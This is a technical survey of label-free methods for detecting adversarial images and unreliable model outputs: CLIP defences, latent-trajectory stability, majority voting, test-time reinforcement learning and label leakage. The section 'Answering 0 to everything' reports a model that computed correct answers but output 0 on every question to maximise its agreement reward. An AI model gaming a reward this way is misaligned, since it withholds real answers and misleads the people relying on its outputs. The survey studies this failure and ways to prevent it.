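ReACT-CLIP runs the image encoder about four times to examine an image, and ten more times on the noisy copies if it corrects the image. It makes the correction if $r+J$ is at least 0.7, where $J$ measures how much CLIP's class probabilities change after a small augmentation of the image.

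The second signal, $J$, matters most for weak attacks, because their values of $r$ overlap with those of clean images. Malik, Aremu and colleagues tested the gate on images that CLIP had originally classified correctly. With $r$ alone, the gate left 74% of clean images untouched and caught 85% of images attacked at 1/255. With $J$ added, it left 95% untouched and caught 93%. For attacks at 4/255 and above, it caught at least 99.7% with or without $J$. Because larger attacks are easier to detect, ReACT-CLIP classifies slightly more images correctly at 16/255 than at 1/255.

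## Trajectory stability across layers and steps

Embedding drift compares the embeddings before and after a disturbance. A defender can also examine the path to a single answer, on the theory that a reliable computation settles while an unreliable one keeps changing. Several measurements do this, and they differ in what counts as a step. In a generative solver, which builds its output gradually, a step is one update of the unfinished output. When researchers filter an image in stages, each step removes more detail, and they record when the embedding changes. Inside a network, a step can be the move from one layer to the next. For language models that write out their reasoning, it can also be a step of the argument.

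A model's prediction can settle on the wrong class. Suppose a model classifies two pictures of cats and produces a provisional class after each of six steps.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | fox | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Picture B | dog | dog | dog | fox | cat | cat |

The answer for picture A settles on "dog" at step 2, which is wrong, and the answer for picture B settles on "cat" at step 5, which is right. A rule that accepts only answers unchanged for the last three steps accepts "dog" and rejects "cat". If the rule then replaces a rejected answer with the one that lasted longest, it changes B's answer to "dog" as well.

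### Terminal speed and dwell time

Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Driving Reaction Trajectories via Latent Flow Matching*, apply a rule of this kind to chemistry. Their model predicts the product of a reaction from its reactants. An encoder turns the reactants into a vector $z$, and a trained network $v$ gives the velocity at which $z$ should move. A solver follows this velocity in small steps from time 0 to time 1,

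$$z_{i+1}\approx z_i+v(z_i,t_i,c)\,\Delta t,$$

where $c$ describes conditions such as the solvent and the catalyst. A decoder turns the final vector into a molecule. It can do the same with any intermediate vector, so one can see which molecule the model would have predicted if it had stopped earlier.

*Terminal speed* is the average distance that $z$ moves per step over the last 30% of the path. *Dwell time* is the number of steps at the end of the path over which the decoded molecule stays the same. If terminal speed is above 0.15 and dwell time is below 3, the gate rejects the final molecule and returns to an intermediate one that lasted for more steps while $z$ moved more slowly. It also rejects any output that is chemically invalid or identical to the reactants.

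Shen and Zhang wanted to catch overshooting, where the path reaches the right product and then leaves it. They found these cases by comparing the intermediate molecules with the true product, which is possible only in a test.

| Path without the gate | Reactions | Gate intervened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended at the right product | 36,057 | 8.2% | 82 spoiled |
| Reached the right product, ended at a wrong one | 655 | 26.0% | 124 rescued (18.9%) |
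| Reached the right product, went back to the reactants | 32 | 100% | 27 rescued (84.4%) |
| Never reached the right product, ended at a wrong one | 2,995 | 13.1% | none rescued |
| Never reached the right product, ended at the reactants | 245 | 100% | none rescued |

Overall accuracy rose from 90.17% to 90.33%. The high rate of 84.4% is little evidence that speed or dwell time work as warning signs, because the check for unchanged reactants triggers the gate in all of those cases. Speed and dwell time only helped choose the replacement.

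In about three quarters of all errors, as in picture A, the path never reaches the right product, so intervening wouldn't have helped. The gate left 87% of these alone. Many reactions are like picture B. By the rates in the table, more than three quarters of the gate's interventions were on outputs that were already right. This did little damage, presumably because the replacement was usually the same molecule.

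High terminal speed is a doubtful warning sign for this model. The network is trained to predict the same velocity at every point between reactants and product, equal to the difference between their vectors. A perfectly trained model would therefore reach the product without slowing down, and its terminal speed would depend only on the distance between the two vectors. Shen and Zhang observe that the model has no stable resting point at the product, and that many overshooting paths stay there for at least five steps and leave only at the last one.

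The threshold also depends on the solver. With 40 steps instead of 20, each step covers about half the distance, so the threshold of 0.15 would have to drop to roughly 0.075.

Shen and Zhang also studied the shape of the path. *Path inefficiency* is the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends:

$$\eta=\frac{\sum_i\|z_{i+1}-z_i\|}{\|z_{\text{end}}-z_{\text{start}}\|}.$$

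Reaction classes with more winding paths tended to have lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.59. The best predictor was whether even the least well-directed step pointed towards the end of the path, with a correlation of 0.70. But these correlations come from only eight classes, because a ninth with very low accuracy was excluded as an outlier. With eight points, even 0.70 falls just short of the usual 5% significance level. The correlations also compare classes with each other, so they don't show that straighter paths are more often right within a class.

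Curvature, which measures how abruptly the path changes direction or speed, had almost no correlation with accuracy. Shen and Zhang suggest that the path may need to turn sharply to reach the right product for a difficult reaction. If so, rejecting unsteady paths would discard some of the model's correct answers to hard cases.

### Removing detail in stages

A low-pass filter keeps an image's broad shapes (low frequencies) and removes fine detail (high frequencies). In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied increasingly strong low-pass filters to 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared CLIP's embedding of each filtered image with that of the original. The embeddings of clean images changed gradually, even with added random noise. Those of attacked images changed abruptly once the filter removed the middle and high frequencies, even for attacks of size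 1/255.

The proposed explanation is that CLIP is most sensitive to high frequencies. In the main version of CLIP used, about 89% of the loss gradient's energy lies at those frequencies, so an attacker who wants a large effect from tiny pixel changes will also concentrate the changes there. An attack confined to low frequencies needed a pixel-change limit of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack with a limit of 2/255, and it left visible wavy patterns.

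The defence, CSR, applies one filter of fixed strength to get a smoothed image $x_{\text{low}}$, rather than using the stages. It leaves the original image alone if the cosine similarity between $f(x)$ and $f(x_{\text{low}})$ is at least 0.85. It therefore compares two end points, much like embedding drift but with blur instead of noise.

If the similarity is below 0.85, CSR runs three PGD steps that change each pixel value by at most 4/255, looking for an image $x'$ with a high value of

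$$\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x'),f(x_{\text{low}})\big)-\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x'),f(x)\big).$$

The second term pushes away from the suspicious embedding, as TTC does, and the first adds a pull towards the embedding of the smoothed image. CSR keeps the best candidate it finds, which may not be the last.

Over 16 datasets, under ten-step PGD at 1/255, CSR raised average robust accuracy from about 1% to 58.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 63.6% to 62.9%. In the same test, TTC reached 24.5% robust accuracy and R-TPT reached 51.2%. The same filter and threshold worked across datasets. The ROC-AUC for telling clean from attacked images was above 95% on all 15 datasets where Nie and colleagues report it. With CSR, a clean image took 4.2 milliseconds instead of 3.4, and an attacked one took about 26.

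On four of the datasets, CSR was *more* accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. For types of aircraft, the figures were 31.2% and 22.7%. Merely undoing an attack shouldn't do better than never having been attacked. Nie and colleagues think that the attack leaves information about the decision boundary in the image, which CSR then exploits. Since the attacker used the true label to compute the attack, some of this is probably information about the label itself. Another of their tests fits this explanation. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR reached 60.3% when PGD pushed the image away from the true class's sentence, but only 49.7% when PGD used no label. (The label-free attack may also be harder to undo for other reasons.)

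CSR fails when its filter doesn't remove the attack. Nie and colleagues tested an attack that shifts the colours of the whole image. The shift contains little fine detail for the filter to remove, so the smoothed image is corrupted too, and accuracy was 3.7%, barely above the 2.2% without a defence. Against an adversarial patch in one corner, CSR still reached 57.3% accuracy.

### The path through a language model's layers

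A language model passes its text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of internal vectors (hidden states) into the next. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average these vectors over all tokens of the answer. This gives one vector per layer, and a chain $h_0\to h_1\to\dots\to h_L$ for the whole answer. For each step in the chain, they measure the distance $M$ and the angle $A$ between neighbouring vectors, and compute

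$$\text{CoE-R}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_l,h_{l+1})}{M(h_0,h_L)}-\frac{A(h_l,h_{l+1})}{A(h_0,h_L)}\right).$$

For example, suppose a model has three layers, and its first and last vectors are 10 apart and at an angle of 90°. If the steps are 6, 8 and 7 long, the path is 2.1 times as long as the direct route. If they turn by 40°, 50° and 45°, the total turn is 1.5 times the angle between the first and last vectors. The score is (2.1 − 1.5)/3 = 0.2. A higher score is supposed to mean that the answer is more likely to be right.

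The formula doesn't use the true label, but Wang and colleagues used labels to choose its signs. They first compared right and wrong answers by one model, Qwen2-7B, and found that right answers took longer detours and turned through smaller angles. Their main test includes the four datasets they used for this comparison.

Apart from the division by $L$, the distance term is the same as Shen and Zhang's path inefficiency. Winding paths were associated with lower accuracy in the chemistry model but with correct answers in Qwen2-7B. Wang and colleagues compare the detours to careful human deliberation, but it is equally natural to read a direct path as a sign of certainty, which would fit the chemistry result. Labelled data are needed to tell which interpretation holds for a given model.

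A variant, CoE-C, treats each step as a complex number with length $M$ and angle $A$, averages these numbers and takes the length of the result. This makes it less sensitive to a single extreme value. If all steps turn by the same angle, the size of that angle doesn't affect CoE-C, so the score penalises uneven turning. The table shows the ROC-AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over seven models; guessing would give 50%.

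| | Best earlier method | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.1% | 69.4% | 75.2% |
| Reasoning | 55.2% | 63.2% | 63.5% |
| Knowledge | 56.1% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 59.3% | 66.5% | 65.0% |

The scores beat the earlier methods in every row, but outside mathematics they are still weak.

CoE-R also fails to transfer to some models, which is not visible in the averages. On mathematics, it reached 84.3% with Qwen2-72B but only 38.4% with Qwen1.5-7B, where wrong answers usually scored *higher* than right ones. Reversing the score would have helped, but the model's owner would need labels to know that. The angle term caused this failure, since distance alone reached 74.9% on that model and CoE-C reached 77.2%. Even when the ranking is good, the owner has to choose a threshold, and CoE-C uses raw distances, whose scale varies from model to model.

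*Beyond Speedup* (2026) adapts the method to the key-value cache, which language models already store to speed up generation. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) uses the method as a baseline for a newer score based on the geometry of reasoning.

### Steps of reasoning

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) directly measures how early a language model settles on an answer. It cuts off the written reasoning partway through, has the model complete it many times, and counts how often the model reaches its original final answer. Right answers were not always more stable than wrong ones by this measure, because models can settle on a wrong answer very early, as happened with picture A.

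*Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) compared the reasoning paths behind right and wrong answers in COCONUT, a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. It measured how tightly successive vectors cluster, how sharply the path bends, how similar neighbouring steps are, and how direct the whole path is. None of these measures differed substantially between the two groups.

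Other methods train on labels to get more information from the internal states. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) summarises each chain of reasoning in 12 numbers, such as how much an internal "energy" fluctuates from step to step and how often the model returns to an earlier state. It splits the data into training, validation and test sets with the same mix of right and wrong answers, and tunes its thresholds on the validation set. Its detector matched or beat most baselines in tests on three model families.

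In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a linear classifier trained on hidden states predicted whether the reasoning was correct with a ROC-AUC of 95%, compared with 82% for agreement among repeated answers and 67% for the model's stated confidence. The classifier already reached 79% at the first step, before any error had appeared in the text. At least in some models, hidden states evidently contain far more information about correctness than the shape of the path does, but extracting it took labelled examples. The researchers could not use this information to correct errors. When they inserted hidden states from correct reasoning into incorrect reasoning, the output became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero.

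### NeuroTrace and labelled attacks

Detectors of adversarial examples can also rely on labels even when their only input is internal activity. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to record how a network processes an image. Each node is a group of neurons with statistics on its activity, and the edges carry the weights between consecutive layers. A second network then classifies the whole graph as clean or attacked.

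This second network learns from labelled examples. For each attack on CIFAR-10, Ben Hmida and colleagues trained it on 800 clean and 800 attacked images. As with Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, the labels only mark images as clean or attacked. The detector therefore depends on the attacks its developers chose. It also doesn't detect whether the answer is correct, because an attack can fail to change the answer and the classifier can get a clean image wrong.

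When trained and tested on the same attack, the detector was right on 96.8% to 99% of images. Accuracy was still between 96.7% and 100% when the detector was trained on attacks that use the model's gradients and tested on attacks that only query the model, or the reverse. This suggests that the two kinds of attack disturb the network in similar ways.

These results come from favourable conditions. The percentages in the transfer test are consistent with a sample of only 30 clean and 30 attacked images per attack. The attacks could also change each pixel value by up to 30% of its full range, or about 76 of 255 steps, compared with 1 to 16 steps in the tests of CLIP. Such large changes probably leave much clearer traces inside the network than small ones. Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who try to evade the detector.

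The method is also slow. The paper gives an extraction time of 15 to 25 milliseconds per image in one place, but its measurements for the same network show 16 to 21 *seconds* per graph. It recommends the current version for auditing and investigating incidents, where a delay matters less.

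## Agreement among a language model's own answers

Trajectory stability examines a single run of a model. A language model can also give different answers when run repeatedly on the same question, because it picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities. In *self-consistency*, the user samples several answers, each with its own reasoning, and keeps the final answer that occurs most often. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). It requires no labels, only final answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

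### When voting helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. With five samples, the majority is right if at least three of them are:

$$P=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

Majority voting makes the answer a model already tends to give more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. With five independent samples and two possible answers, a 60% chance of being right becomes 68.3%, and a 40% chance becomes 31.7%. With 101 samples, these become about 98% and 2%.

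With more than two possible answers, the most frequent one can win with less than half of the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 40% and each of six wrong answers with probability 10%. A vote over five samples, with ties broken at random, then picks the right answer 59.6% of the time. If all the wrong samples gave the same wrong answer, the figure would be 31.7%, as before. A single sample is right 40% of the time in both cases, so whether voting helps depends on how often the model repeats the same wrong answer.

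On hard mathematics problems, a model's wrong answers differ a good deal from one another. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 134 such problems after a little training. A single sample was right 34.4% of the time. The most frequent of 64 answers was right on 59.0% of the problems, and at least one of the 64 was right on 85.5%. So on about a quarter of the problems, the model produced the right answer but gave a wrong one more often.

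Samples from one model on one question are independent in the sense that one draw doesn't influence the next. But applying the formula to a model's average accuracy is a mistake, because questions differ in difficulty. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, a majority vote over five samples raises its accuracy to 68.3%. If it has an 80% chance on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, its average is also 60%, but voting raises it only to 63.0%. If it always gets the same 60% of the questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest, voting doesn't change its accuracy.

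Different models often make the same mistakes, so asking five of them may not solve this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-option questions, models that picked wrong options at random would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

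Suppose five models are each right 60% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they all give the same answer on half of the questions and err independently on the other half, the majority is right 64.1% of the time, so the correlation removes half of the gain from voting.

### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers doesn't work for free text, where "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, group sampled answers by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. With $p_c$ for the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

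$$H_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c .$$

If six of ten answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 0.90. Ordinary entropy over words would also count differences in phrasing, which don't reflect uncertainty about the answer.

Semantic entropy is zero whether all ten answers mean Sydney or all ten mean Canberra, so it can't distinguish an error that the model repeats every time from a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to detect a narrower kind of error, in which the model makes up an arbitrary answer that changes from one sample to the next. Drawing more samples doesn't help with a repeated error, because the model keeps making it.

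Agreement distinguished right reasoning from wrong fairly well in the tests of hidden states described earlier, but a related measure failed to predict how well a model would learn. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's responses by their line of reasoning and computed the entropy over the groups. During training on eight mathematics problems, a Llama model's reasoning stayed more varied than a Qwen model's, but the Llama model improved less on new problems. The measure became more informative when they first discarded responses whose reasoning didn't support the final answer, since varied reasoning can come from exploration or from several bad justifications for one memorised answer.

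### Test-time reinforcement learning

Self-consistency leaves the model as it is. *TTRL*, by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), trains the model to agree with its own majority. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, and it works as follows:

1. Sample many answers to an unlabelled test question. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, follow the original setting of 64.
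2. Take the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give each sample a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label, and 0 otherwise.
4. Subtract the average reward for that question, divide by the standard deviation, and change the model's weights so that samples with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely.
5. Repeat with the other test questions, and go through the set again with the updated model.

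For example, if five of eight samples answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9, the average reward is 0.625. The five samples get a weight of +0.77 in the update and the other three get −1.29. These numbers are the same whether the true answer is 12, 15 or 9. If all eight samples agree, every reward equals the average, so the question no longer contributes to the update.

Mehrish and Vascon (2026) compared training on the majority vote with their own method, CoRE, which uses a more elaborate vote. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, mostly mathematics, and ran each combination three times. Training on the majority vote raised accuracy by 20.4 percentage points on average, and CoRE raised it by 21.7.

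CoRE connects two samples if their final answers match, and strengthens the connection if their reasoning texts are similar and the model was confident in both. A repeated calculation then shifts weight towards the group whose members support each other most. Each group starts with a weight proportional to its size, so a smaller group needs stronger connections to win. For a group of $n$ right answers to beat $m$ wrong ones, its connections must be more than $(m-1)/(n-1)$ times as strong. With 8 right answers and 24 wrong ones, the factor is about 3.3. Higher confidence in the right answers lowers this threshold, and higher confidence in the wrong ones raises it.

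The average lead of 1.3 points conceals large differences in both directions.

| | Before training | Majority vote | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 31.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 47.9% | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GPQA | 17.6% | 27.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 23.5% | 21.2% | 28.7% |

MATH-500 contains competition problems, and GPQA contains hard science questions. On GPQA, majority voting made the larger mathematics model slightly worse. With a confidence-weighted vote that left out CoRE's connections, the same model scored 36.2%, well above its score with CoRE.

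Even the large gains are weaker evidence for voting than they look. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work in which Qwen models improved with rewards unrelated to correctness. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to finish its solution and state the answer in the expected form, which almost any reward on final answers could encourage.

Training on true answers gives an idea of how much improvement the majority vote misses. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy rose from 33.2% to 51.6% when the majority vote guided training, and to 78.7% when the true answers did. The 78.7% is an upper bound, not a realistic target, because the model was tested on the same problems whose answers had guided its training.

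Asking the same question in several ways makes the vote depend less on wording. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model rephrase each question and takes a joint vote over all versions. With Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on four sets of questions was 31.7% before training, 54.0% with TTRL and 61.5% with the rephrasings. But when the model rephrases a question, it is given its own majority answer and told to write versions with that answer. If the answer is wrong, the model could change the question to fit it.

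### Convergence on the most common answer

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove what majority-vote training does to one question in the long run. Let $p$ be the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer. A training round rewards these responses but also penalises the model for moving far from its current state, with a strength of $\beta$. The best solution multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor:

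$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, three full rounds raise the probability $p$ of a majority answer from 40% to 64%, 83% and then 93%. In practice, a single update achieves only part of a full round's increase. According to Theorem 1, $p$ still converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and $p$ rises at every step. (The steps must also not shrink too fast, because otherwise $p$ could keep rising but level off at, say, 60%.) The proof never uses the true answer, so if the initial majority is wrong, the model converges to a wrong answer.

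Much here depends on the assumption that the majority answer stays fixed, which is least plausible when two answers start out almost equally common. But the answer a model initially preferred usually did win when He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with a reward for low entropy instead of a vote. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Of the other three, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

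They also trained the same model on a larger set of about 17,000 problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers did as well as training on true answers, or slightly better. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Careful tuning only delayed the decline. With the most stable settings, the decline came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

They also tested four confidence rewards. With one of them, self-certainty, performance declined about as slowly as with voting, but the other three failed sooner and in other ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the model wrote very short responses, because each extra word lowers that probability. Both rewards for low entropy made the model repeat itself, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Image classifiers can similarly lower their entropy by favouring one class. Voting avoided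 these failures, probably because it counts only final answers and ignores the wording, but it also has a shortcut.

### Answering 0 to everything

A model rewarded for agreeing with the majority vote among its own answers can get the full reward by giving the same final answer to every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could do this by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Rahman and colleagues then observed it in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained on science questions. They report that after 846 steps the model gave 0 as its final answer regardless of the question. All samples agreed, so it received the maximum reward of 1.0.

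In one of the two responses shown, the model was asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water for a given concentration. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it correctly derived the top speed of a wheel with friction and again answered 0. The model could still solve both problems, but it had learned not to report the result. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means that the model raises the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

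Once every sample gives the same answer, the vote no longer pushes the model in any direction, so it can't undo the damage. Semantic entropy is then zero, so it doesn't reveal the damage. Comparing answers across questions would reveal it, since unrelated science questions rarely all have the answer 0. This check is easier for free-form answers than for image classes, where a long run of "cat" predictions may mean that the photographs are all of cats.

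Zhang and colleagues proposed to prevent such shortcuts by rewarding the reasoning as well. After each step, their method checks which of the sampled final answers the model assigns the highest probability. A response gets a higher reward if its own answer ranks first after most steps and stays first from an early step onward. A Llama model trained this way reached 51.2% accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with 51.8% when trained on true answers. The method doesn't fully remove the problem, because a wrong answer can also rank first early and stay there.

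### How wrong votes can still improve a model

He and colleagues trained the model on single problems where the response with the highest reward was mostly wrong, and it began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Their theorem doesn't explain this, because it treats each question separately, while the model uses the same weights for all of them.

Wilson and colleagues base their explanation on this. A training step adds up the updates from a batch of questions, and they found that a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on the model's output for that question. It does harm only if the wrong labels on many questions push the weights in the same direction.

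For a batch of $B$ questions, they compare the error in the update with the update from true labels:

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

$R$ is the size of the part that points in a wrong direction, relative to the true-label update. $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong, and $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the error and of the true-label update for one question. $\rho_e$ measures how closely the errors on different questions agree in direction, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the true-label updates.

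Suppose 40% of the majorities are wrong, $s_e$ equals $s_g$, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors have no common direction, they average out as the batch grows, and $R$ falls from 0.26 for 256 questions to 0.04 for 10,000. If the errors agree with each other as much as the true-label updates do, their shared part does not average out, and $R$ falls only from 0.45 to 0.40 over the same range.

In the main model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen, the true-label updates for questions with a correct majority had an average cosine similarity of 0.022. For the errors of the majority vote, the average was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards. On five models, the average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the average update from true labels, within the margin of error.

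They tested the explanation by corrupting true labels. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the direction of the average update intact. Reversing the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones reduced the update's cosine similarity with the true direction to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the cosine was negative, so the update pointed away from the true direction. The error rate alone therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether training will work.

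These measurements probably make the vote look somewhat better than it is. They leave out questions on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, 92 of the 256 in the first batch, because true labels produce no update there. But when the answers are all wrong and disagree with each other, the vote still produces an update, which always rewards a wrong answer. The omitted questions also include the hardest ones for the model, where its answers seem most likely to share the same mistake.

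Training on other problems did correct some wrong majorities. The initial model had a wrong majority on 66 of the 134 hard problems. After 20 steps of training with voting, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

Training with true labels still worked better. On all of MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote training raised it to 77.2%. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that moving in the right direction at each step doesn't guarantee the same result. Over the nine steps they examined, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

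### How a wrong majority locks in

A wrong answer that barely affects any single update can still become the model's dominant answer to a question after many updates. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how likely each answer is to become dominant. They use multiple-choice questions and call a question *locked in* once one option reaches a probability of 95%. They kept training on 1,792 locked-in questions, and none of the answers changed.

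When two options start out close together, chance decides which one wins. A few extra votes for one option increase its probability, which brings it more votes in the next round. If each option has its own adjustable score, the runner-up wins with a probability of about

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\zeta}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where $\zeta$ is the initial gap between the two logits, $\eta$ the step size, $\bar\sigma$ the accumulated noise from sampling the votes, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The runner-up wins 50% of the time if the gap is zero, 31% if the gap is half of $\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}$, and 2% if it is twice that.

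A smaller step size reduces the influence of chance. Cutting it to a quarter halves the noise and lowers the 31% to 16%. The initial leader then wins more often, as in the theorem of He and colleagues, but it may be the wrong answer. If it is, the smaller step size makes the right answer less likely to win by luck.

In a real network, the options don't have separate scores. An update that lowers the probability of an unpopular option can also lower that of one of the two leading options, if the network computes both with the same weights. The initial leader can therefore lose even with very small steps. Hwang and colleagues measured these links between options before training and simulated how the options' probabilities would change during training. For three models, the simulation predicted the winning answers better than a standard statistical model they had fitted to the outcomes. The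 simulation predicts which option will win, not whether that option is right, and it covers only single-token answers without written reasoning.

Lin and colleagues tracked individual problems during ordinary TTRL, with the models writing out their reasoning. Across three models and two sets of mathematics problems, the models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems both before and after training. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolvable to solved. The last two figures are not quite comparable, because a problem counts as learned only if the model could not solve it at all before training, while any problem it sometimes solved can count as degraded. Most of the 13 wrong majority answers that were corrected in Wilson and colleagues' study would not count as learned here, since the model often had the right answer among its samples.

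Losses on individual problems are easy to overlook when overall accuracy rises. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters became less accurate on 54% of the MATH-500 problems, but its overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because the gains on the other problems were larger.

Lin and colleagues propose the *flip rate*, the share of recent steps at which the majority answer changed, as a warning sign. On MATH-500, 41.1% of the Llama model's samples were right while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% were right after it had fallen. Their method reduces the reward while the majority is unstable, gives a small reward to answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips questions that were once contested but have since settled. For this model, it cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy over four sets of problems from 24.1% to 29.2%.

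The flip rate also falls when the majority settles on the right answer. A falling flip rate can show that the majority is settling on an answer and that intervening later will be harder, but not whether that answer is correct.

### What decides the outcome

For a single question, the outcome depends mainly on whether the right answer is the most common one at the start and on how far the most common answer is ahead of the others. Without labels, the owner can estimate that lead but not whether the most common answer is right.

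For the model as a whole, it matters more whether errors on different questions have something in common. Rewarding 68 instead of 68.4 on one question and a wrong sign on another pushes the weights in unrelated directions. But an answer of 0 can be rewarded on many questions at once, so a larger batch doesn't remove this shared error. That would explain how the results of Rahman and colleagues fit with those of Wilson and colleagues.

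Training length also differs greatly between the two. Wilson and colleagues drew 5,120 questions from about 29,000 over 20 steps, so the model saw few of them twice. Rahman and colleagues used 1,024 questions in their main comparison, with 64 per step. If the model that answered 0 came from such a run, it had seen each question about 50 times by step 846. TTRL is usually closer to the second case, because it trains repeatedly on a small set of test questions.

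Repetition alone isn't enough to cause collapse. He and colleagues found that training on small sets can avoid it because the changes to the model stay local. When they trained on 17,000 problems, performance declined after four passes. The damage that Lin and colleagues describe to performance on individual questions can happen without general collapse.

The model's prior knowledge probably matters most. In the tests of Rahman and colleagues, majority voting produced lasting gains only for Qwen models with extra training in mathematics, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters didn't benefit. The Llama model began to learn from its own votes after the researchers trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. They kept only solutions with a correct final answer, so the improvement in label-free learning relied on labels.

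## How true labels enter tests of label-free methods

Researchers need true labels to count a label-free method's errors in a test. This is harmless if they use the labels only after the method has given its answers. *Label leakage* means that information about the true labels reaches the method earlier, by a route that doesn't exist outside the test. The attacked images may carry traces of the labels, researchers may use the labels to choose settings, or the test program may use them to decide when the method should stop. The method then scores better in the test than it would in real use.

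### Attacks that give away the true class

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gave the first description of the effect, which they called label leaking. They adversarially trained an ImageNet network with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step where PGD takes many small ones:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x,y).$$

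For comparison, they trained a second network with an attack that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so it doesn't use the true label $y$. They tested each network against the attack used to train it, with several limits on the change per pixel (out of 255).

| Attack | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the true class (FGSM) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
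| Towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The first network was up to 12 points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. A single step based on the true label changes an image in a simple, predictable way, and Kurakin and colleagues think the network learned to recognise this change and infer the class from it. They define a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it.

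Leakage can also be too small to notice. A re-examination of an older digit classifier found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had spotted them because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

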